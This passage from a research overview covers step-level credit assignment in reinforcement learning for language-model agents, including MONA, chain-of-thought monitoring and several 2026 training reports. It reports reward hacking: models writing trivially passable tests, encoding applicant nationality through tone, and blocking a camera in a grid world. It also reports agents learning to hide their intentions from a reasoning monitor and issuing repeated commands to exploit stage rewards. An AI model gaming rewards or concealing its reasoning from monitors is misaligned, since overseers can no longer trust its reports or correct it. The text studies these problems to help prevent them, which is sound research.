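- **Writing tests and code.** The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ten runs used each method. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, for example by giving all of them the same expected output. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA's measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
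- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version. By construction, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agreed with it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly moved. MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
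- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the attempt when it detected the block. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both into the hole for a double reward. MONA's agent pushed in one block.

The researchers also used the grid world to test the effect of noisy approval. As they added noise, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was still an intermediate horizon long enough for the task but too short for the exploit.

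In MONA, the approval for a step must not depend on what actually happens afterward. In the loan task, the researchers tried generating approval by having a frozen model finish each attempt and scoring the resulting decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. MONA's approval therefore can't come from sampled continuations, which Math-Shepherd uses for labels and VinePPO uses for credit. Both methods let the final result influence early steps, which MONA deliberately prevents. SWiRL is closer to MONA because the step its judge scores gets no reward from later steps.

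The drawback is that a model can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't recognise its early steps as useful. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A judge scoring that move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Little would be lost in the fare task, because the overseer can easily see why an exchange rate is needed, but the loss could be large in research or debugging, where the value of a step may only become clear later.

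MONA also doesn't prevent exploits within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It could also get approval for a harmless restatement, though an overseer who scores progress instead of correctness would give that zero. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for more capable systems, whose exploits people might not be able to detect.

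### What a step does and what it says

A model's reasoning often reveals that it is taking a shortcut, but penalising the text that mentions the shortcut helps only up to a point. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that light training against a monitor of written reasoning improved the company's agents, while heavy training taught them to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

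Suppose two attempts at the fare task both leave out the tax. In one, the model writes in its reasoning that the traveller probably won't check, and in the other it doesn't mention tax. A penalty on the reasoning text applies only to the first attempt, so the update shifts probability toward leaving out the tax silently. A program that checks whether the calculator call includes the factor 1.12 penalises both attempts equally, so the model gains nothing by hiding its reason.

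The loan experiment shows that a model can learn to conceal information even without a penalty on the text. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned a bonus for mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in its tone instead of stating it. The reward for the final decision was enough to teach the model this code, and its existing tendency to avoid mentioning nationality probably explains why it didn't do so openly.

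When a model uses tools, a designer can usually reward what a step does and leave the reasoning unscored, because a program can check the call, its arguments and the resulting files or database entries. The reasoning still shares the step's credit, but that credit depends on the action and its results, so the reasoning's wording matters only if it changes them.

In mathematics without tools, each step is text, so a process reward model has to judge what the policy writes. This is one reason the exploits in this section are so common there. Scoring steps by sampled continuations avoids the problem because the scores depend on final answers, not on how the reasoning reads. This method can't be combined with MONA, however, so a designer has to decide whether multi-step exploits or misleading text is the greater danger in the task. Continuations are the better choice where the final result is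 easy to check and the model can't influence the checker.

*CoT Monitoring* suggests avoiding strong training pressure on the written reasoning, because it is hard to tell when a model has started to disguise its intentions. A monitor can still read the reasoning if its verdicts don't affect the reward. It can flag suspicious attempts for a person, who then corrects the tests, tool permissions or scoring rule that let the shortcut earn reward. Using the verdicts to choose which attempts to train on would put pressure on the reasoning again, because discarding every attempt that admits to a shortcut leaves in the data the attempts that took one without mentioning it.

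## Testing whether step-level training helps

A model can avoid all of these exploits and still gain nothing from step rewards. To find out, a tester has to train at least two models, one with step-level credit and one with whole-attempt credit, and keep everything else the same. This is difficult because step-level methods usually bring other changes with them:

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
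|---|---|
| Base model, prompt and harness | A few extra lines in the prompt can raise the score more than training does |
| Training tasks | One method may train on easier tasks, or discard those that every attempt fails |
| Learning rate and tuning effort | A lower learning rate may explain most of the 14-point loss in the airline experiment |
| Attempts per task, including continuations | VinePPO's comparison with GRPO left out its extra continuations |
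| Tool calls | FACTOR interacted with the environment 3.5 times as often as its baseline |
| Total compute, including judges and critics | CAPO spent over half its training time updating a critic, which GRPO doesn't have |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Picking each run's best checkpoint hides a later collapse |

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score more than training does. In their study of tool-calling evaluation, Liu and colleagues added a few instructions about multi-turn work to the default prompt of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). This raised the multi-turn score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 22.7% to 37.2% without any training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.4%. Comparing the trained model under the new prompt with the untrained model under the old one would make the gain from training look like 16.7 points instead of 2.2.

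Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee equal compute either. In the same study, updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating the attempts. A tester should therefore compare total GPU-hours as well as attempts.

A fair report also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Testing one trained model several times is not enough, because it measures only the noise in the test.

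Finally, an evaluation should measure the quality of individual steps separately from task success. A model may succeed more often because it makes better choices or because it keeps trying for longer and repairs its mistakes, and success rates alone may not distinguish the two.

### How often researchers check

Zhang's survey includes an audit of 42 papers on credit assignment: 15 on reasoning, 23 on agents or a mixture, and 4 on groups of agents. The audit covers what each paper reports about its baseline, equal budgets, ablations, extra cost, uncertainty and the replay of earlier states. It does not rank the methods, because their results come from different tasks and models.

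The survey also records which problems each method is meant to solve, and names a minimum control for each problem:

| Problem | Papers, out of 42 | Minimum control |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can directly check whether a step is correct | 32 | Compare the judge's or critic's scores with sampled continuations or an intervention |
| The same text can hide different states of the environment | 24 | Restore the environment and the hidden execution state |
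| Tokens, tool calls and messages are not comparable units | 20 | Test what happens when the unit is wrong |
| Exact replay is impossible | 19 | Say how states were replayed, and measure the noise between identical replays |
| The history omits something that affects the outcome | 10 | Show that the recorded state is sufficient |

These counts show how many papers need each control, not how many applied it. Two researchers coded the papers independently and agreed on 88.5% of the entries. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in the field as a whole.

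Practice certainly varies. CAPO and iStar used three training seeds, while VETTA's comparison of turn and token credit used one.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the model reports of 2026

In January 2025, the report on DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And using a trained reward model encourages reward hacking, while retraining it takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

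These objections are weaker for tool use, where the harness separates the turns and a program can detect many faulty calls. Some developers now use step-level signals to train tool use, but they still assign most of the credit based on the final result.

One example is *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on a 397-billion-parameter model for scientific work. In its training for agents, every response in an attempt first receives the same advantage $A_i$, as in GRPO. A program then gives each message $k$ a weight $w_{i,k}$ between −1 and 1, and the advantage becomes

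$$\tilde{A}_{i,k} = \begin{cases} w_{i,k}\,A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{if } A_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A message gets a lower weight if it has an invalid format, calls a nonexistent tool, uses wrong arguments, repeats a call, makes a call that fails, or runs into a limit. Suppose attempt A had fetched the exchange rate twice before succeeding. If the attempt's advantage were +0.5, a weight of 0 would give the second call no credit, and a weight of −1 would give it −0.5. The other steps would keep +0.5.

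This rule never adds reward, so a model can't increase its reward by padding an attempt with valid steps. But the rule solves only half of the credit problem, because attempt B has a negative advantage and its correct rate call still gets the full penalty. The report shows rewards rising over 160 training steps for several harnesses, but its account of this training includes no matching run without the weights.

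*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), from the research lab of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, adds rewards for individual actions. It uses rubrics to score each action on qualities such as the accuracy of the tool call and how much useful information the turn gained. During training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the score on a set of validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0.

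The developers also restricted this training to fairly easy tasks with short attempts, which they found more stable for such a small model. The training section reports no outcome-only run on the same tasks, so the 5-point gain may come from training on the tasks rather than from the step-level signals. Both reports show that developers consider these signals practical, but neither measures their effect.

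### Lean4AgenticRL

A direct comparison comes from Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, published in October. Their method trains agents for software repair and terminal work, using the proof language Lean to help check parts of each attempt:

1. The agent explores the task and writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix.
2. A large language model translates the plan into Lean and states what must be true at the start and end of each stage.
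3. A model assigns each step of the attempt to a stage.
4. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a judge model decides the others. The stage reward $\beta$ is +1 if the end conditions hold and −1 if they don't.
5. Code looks for empty activity, such as running the same command three times in a row or printing a fixed message. A step of this kind gets $\gamma = -1$, and all others get 0.

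Let $\alpha$ be 1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. The reward for a step is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \\ -1 + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if } \alpha = -1 \end{cases}$$

and a step with $\gamma = -1$ can get at most −1. These rewards apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, because the final results then provide little or unstable information. In all other groups, every step simply gets $\alpha$. The algorithm compares each step with steps in the same stage of other attempts, not with those that happen to have the same turn number.

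Suppose all four attempts at the fare task fail, but three of them fetch the right rate. GRPO would give no training signal for this group. With step-level rewards, the three correct calls get −0.8 and the wrong one gets −1.2. After subtracting the stage's mean of −0.9 and dividing by the standard deviation, the correct calls each have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73.

In this check, Lean can verify only that meeting a set of conditions completes a stage. Language models write the conditions, divide the attempt into stages and judge whatever a program can't. Another model reviewed 1,200 attempts and found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. These rates are low enough for training to work, but the rewards are far from formally guaranteed.

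Wang and colleagues compared Lean4AgenticRL with outcome-only GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter model. On software tasks, GRPO improved for 15 training steps and then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. Lean4AgenticRL improved steadily for all 30 steps and passed GRPO's best result within the first 10. On terminal tasks, Lean4AgenticRL stayed ahead over 80 training steps, while GRPO improved slowly and unevenly.

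After the 30 steps, the model solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.0% before training. When trained without the penalty for empty activity, it solved only 49.4%. It also issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model, probably because the judge could count these as attempts to fix something. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a few simple rules that keep the model from exploiting the stage rewards.

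However, the methods differ in more than their rewards. Lean4AgenticRL also groups steps by stage and relies on other language models to label every attempt. Wang and colleagues show one curve for each method, and their GRPO run is a weak baseline because it loses all its progress within 20 steps. Better settings might have improved it. They later trained the 9-billion-parameter model for longer and with larger batches, reaching 64.2%, but without an outcome-only run at that scale.

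### Two results without a gain

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, trained agents in an environment where an 8-billion-parameter model plays the user, the tools and the grader. By default, they apply GRPO to one grade for the whole attempt. In a separate experiment, they instead used a grade for each turn. These are the scores of Qwen3-4B on BFCL, in percent:

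| Advantage | Single-turn, synthetic | Single-turn, from users | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | 88.96 | 81.35 | 35.62 |
| Each turn | 88.31 | 81.94 | 33.00 |

The turn-level version scored 2.6 points lower where turn-level credit should help most. This is weak evidence of harm, because the 95% interval for the whole-attempt score, 32.4 to 39.0, includes the turn-level score of 33.00. The interval also covers only the noise in the test, not variation between training runs, which the researchers did not repeat.

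Tang and colleagues call their turn-level design naive, and its formula shows why. A turn with grade $r_t$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} (r_t + 1)/2 & \text{if } r_t \ge 0 \\ (r_t - 1)/2 & \text{if } r_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

A neutral turn with a grade of 0 therefore gets +0.5, so training reinforces turns that achieved nothing. The calculation doesn't compare the turn with other attempts or use the final grade. The experiment is better evidence against replacing the final reward with raw turn grades than against step-level credit in general.

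Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on either 700 single-turn examples or 700 multi-turn examples from the same sources. The model's multi-turn score on BFCL fell from 22.7% to 20.2% with single-turn data and to 15.9% with multi-turn data. The drop with multi-turn data is much larger than the variation between tests, but each kind of training was run only once.

They attribute this to errors that accumulate in recorded conversations, where a step labelled as correct may follow from an earlier mistake or lead to a later one. Multi-turn data can still be useful, since the later rise from 37.2% to 39.4% came from training on 2,600 more carefully filtered multi-turn examples. The experiment did not test step rewards, but it shows that a poor training set could hide the benefit of a good method of assigning credit.

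### What multi-turn training improves

None of these comparisons tests whether the trained model makes better individual choices. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in November, in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, GiGPO and token-level PPO, with 16 attempts per task for each method. The four main tasks were crossing a simulated frozen lake, writing and revising programs (DeepCoder-MT), calling functions (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL).

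They measured success with Pass@(K,T), a metric from earlier work. It is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each may use up to $T$ turns. In the fare task, an attempt with three turns succeeds half the time, so Pass@(1,3) is 50% and Pass@(4,3) is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%. With only two turns, the model has to skip the calculator. If it then succeeds one time in ten, Pass@(4,2) is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%.

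With the full number of turns, the trained models still outperformed the untrained ones as the number of attempts, $K$, grew to 128. This differs from earlier findings on single-turn reasoning, where reinforcement learning did not extend what the base model could achieve with many attempts. Reducing the number of turns had a different effect. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with $K = 8$, in percent. The last column gives results for training with a varying turn limit.

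| Task and turn limit | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO | GRPO, varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 25% of turns | 30.3 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
| Frozen lake, all 70 turns | 61.6 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| Programs, 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 38.1 |
| Programs, all 10 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 61.2 |
| Function calls, 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Function calls, all 24 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 30.8 |
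| Databases, 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 28.9 |
| Databases, all 10 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |

GRPO's lead of 10.7 points on programming became a deficit of 4.8 points when the model had only a quarter of the turns. Impossible tasks can't explain this reversal, because each programming turn submits a complete program, so every problem can be solved in one turn. Some frozen-lake and function-calling tasks, however, are impossible with so few turns.

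To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same states, taking half from each model's attempts. Each model proposed 16 next steps per state. On the frozen lake, the researchers calculated the exact value of each step, assuming perfect play afterwards. For programs, they used the share of unit tests passed.

The GRPO model's steps were better on average in only 42.8% of states on the lake and 46.8% in programming. The researchers then introduced a mistake before each state, either a move away from the goal or an edit that made a program fail more tests. After these mistakes, the GRPO model chose better steps in 65.7% of states on the lake and 67.3% in programming. It also recovered and succeeded more often than the untrained model, at 51.3% versus 38.6% on the lake and 38.5% versus 22.9% in programming.

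A check on BFCL used naturally occurring mistakes. In 191 attempts with a faulty call, the trained model corrected the call on its next turn 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. Its advantage also grew later in an attempt. Training therefore seems to have improved recovery from mistakes more than first choices, which explains why the gains depended on enough turns being available.

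The measures of step quality have limits. A program that passes fewer tests now may still help show what is wrong, and the best move under perfect play may not be best for a model that plays imperfectly. So although the trained model's steps were no better by these measures, they were not necessarily worse for the way that model works. In one training run on programming, though, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331 while the average step quality fell by 0.097.

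Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly helps the model combine steps that were already plausible. On terminal tasks, the untrained model gave the trained model's actions about the same probability as its own. But the trained model's complete successful attempts had a log-probability about 228 higher under the trained model than under the untrained one. For the untrained model's successful attempts, the difference was 26. Small changes at each turn can add up to a large change over a whole attempt. However, the whole-attempt measurement includes the reasoning text and the action measurement doesn't, so some of the gap may reflect a change in wording.

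On the frozen lake, training with the exact value of every step reduced the problem by keeping performance more stable across turn limits. GiGPO and PPO also helped the smaller model. GiGPO can compare steps well in this task because the same positions recur often, but its benefit was not consistent even in this simple environment. With the 8-billion-parameter model and all 70 turns, GiGPO scored 71.5% and GRPO scored 78.0%.

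In the more realistic tasks, the available methods helped little under tight limits. GiGPO rarely finds two identical states in programming, and its results there were almost the same as GRPO's with the smaller model and about 3 to 8 points lower with the larger one. PPO was a few points better than GRPO at function calling and mostly worse at programming and databases. Step scores from a strong judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, were not consistently useful either. The study doesn't rule out every form of step-level credit, because it did not include CAPO, which had beaten both GiGPO and PPO in CAPO's own experiments.

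BudgetMix, a much simpler change, helped more. For each task, the trainer draws a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the full number and tells the model how many turns remain. The reward stays the same. Averaged over all tasks and limits, this raised the smaller model's score under GRPO from 39.5% to 44.3%. Without BudgetMix, switching to GiGPO gave 40.9% and switching to PPO gave 40.3%. BudgetMix raised the larger model's score from 45.5% to 50.6%. It also stopped the decline in step quality, presumably because early mistakes do more harm under a tight limit. Variation between training seeds isn't reported, but the gain appeared for both models and all three algorithms.

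### A test to run

The following test separates the effect of better credit assignment from the effects of other changes that a step-level method introduces. It works for any task whose states a program can restore.

1. Before training, write down the main measure of success, the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost, and which checkpoint to test. The last checkpoint is a safe choice.
2. Train four versions of the same base model on the same tasks, with the same prompt and harness:

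| Version | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Final result only | Baseline |
| Outcome-plus | Final result only, with extra attempts until it uses as much compute as Step | Shows what the extra compute could do by itself |
| Step | The step-level method | The method under test |
| Shuffled | The same step scores, randomly exchanged among the steps of each attempt | Shows whether it matters which step gets which score |

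3. Try the same number of learning rates and clipping limits for each version, and choose among them on a separate set of tasks.
4. Train each version with five random seeds. If 20 runs cost too much, use a smaller model or leave out Shuffled before reducing the number of seeds.
5. Test on new tasks with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the turns, and report success for one attempt and for eight. Record the tokens, tool calls and GPU-hours as well.
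6. Save 200 ordinary states and 200 states that follow a mistake, half of each from Outcome-plus and half from Step. Let both models propose two next steps from every state, and let the untrained model finish the task four times after each. This takes 6,400 completions.
7. Compare the average success rates after the two models' steps, separately for ordinary states and states after a mistake. Each difference has a standard error of about 2 points. Counting which model wins in each state would be less reliable, because eight completions per model leave many winners to chance.
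8. Calculate the differences between versions with 95% intervals based on the five seeds, and read them together with the step results.

In step 6, the same model finishes every attempt, so any difference in results comes from the proposed step. This can undervalue a step that only the trained model can follow up on, so it is worth repeating part of the test with the trained model finishing the attempts.

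| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Step beats Outcome but not Outcome-plus | The extra compute produced the gain |
| Shuffled does as well as Step | The updates became larger or more frequent, but the credit was no more accurate |
| Success rises, but steps improve only after mistakes | The model recovers better and will lose much of its lead when turns are scarce |
| Step scores rise, but success and step quality don't | The model is exploiting the scores, or they measure the wrong thing |
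| Step beats Outcome-plus and Shuffled at every turn limit | More accurate credit produced the gain |
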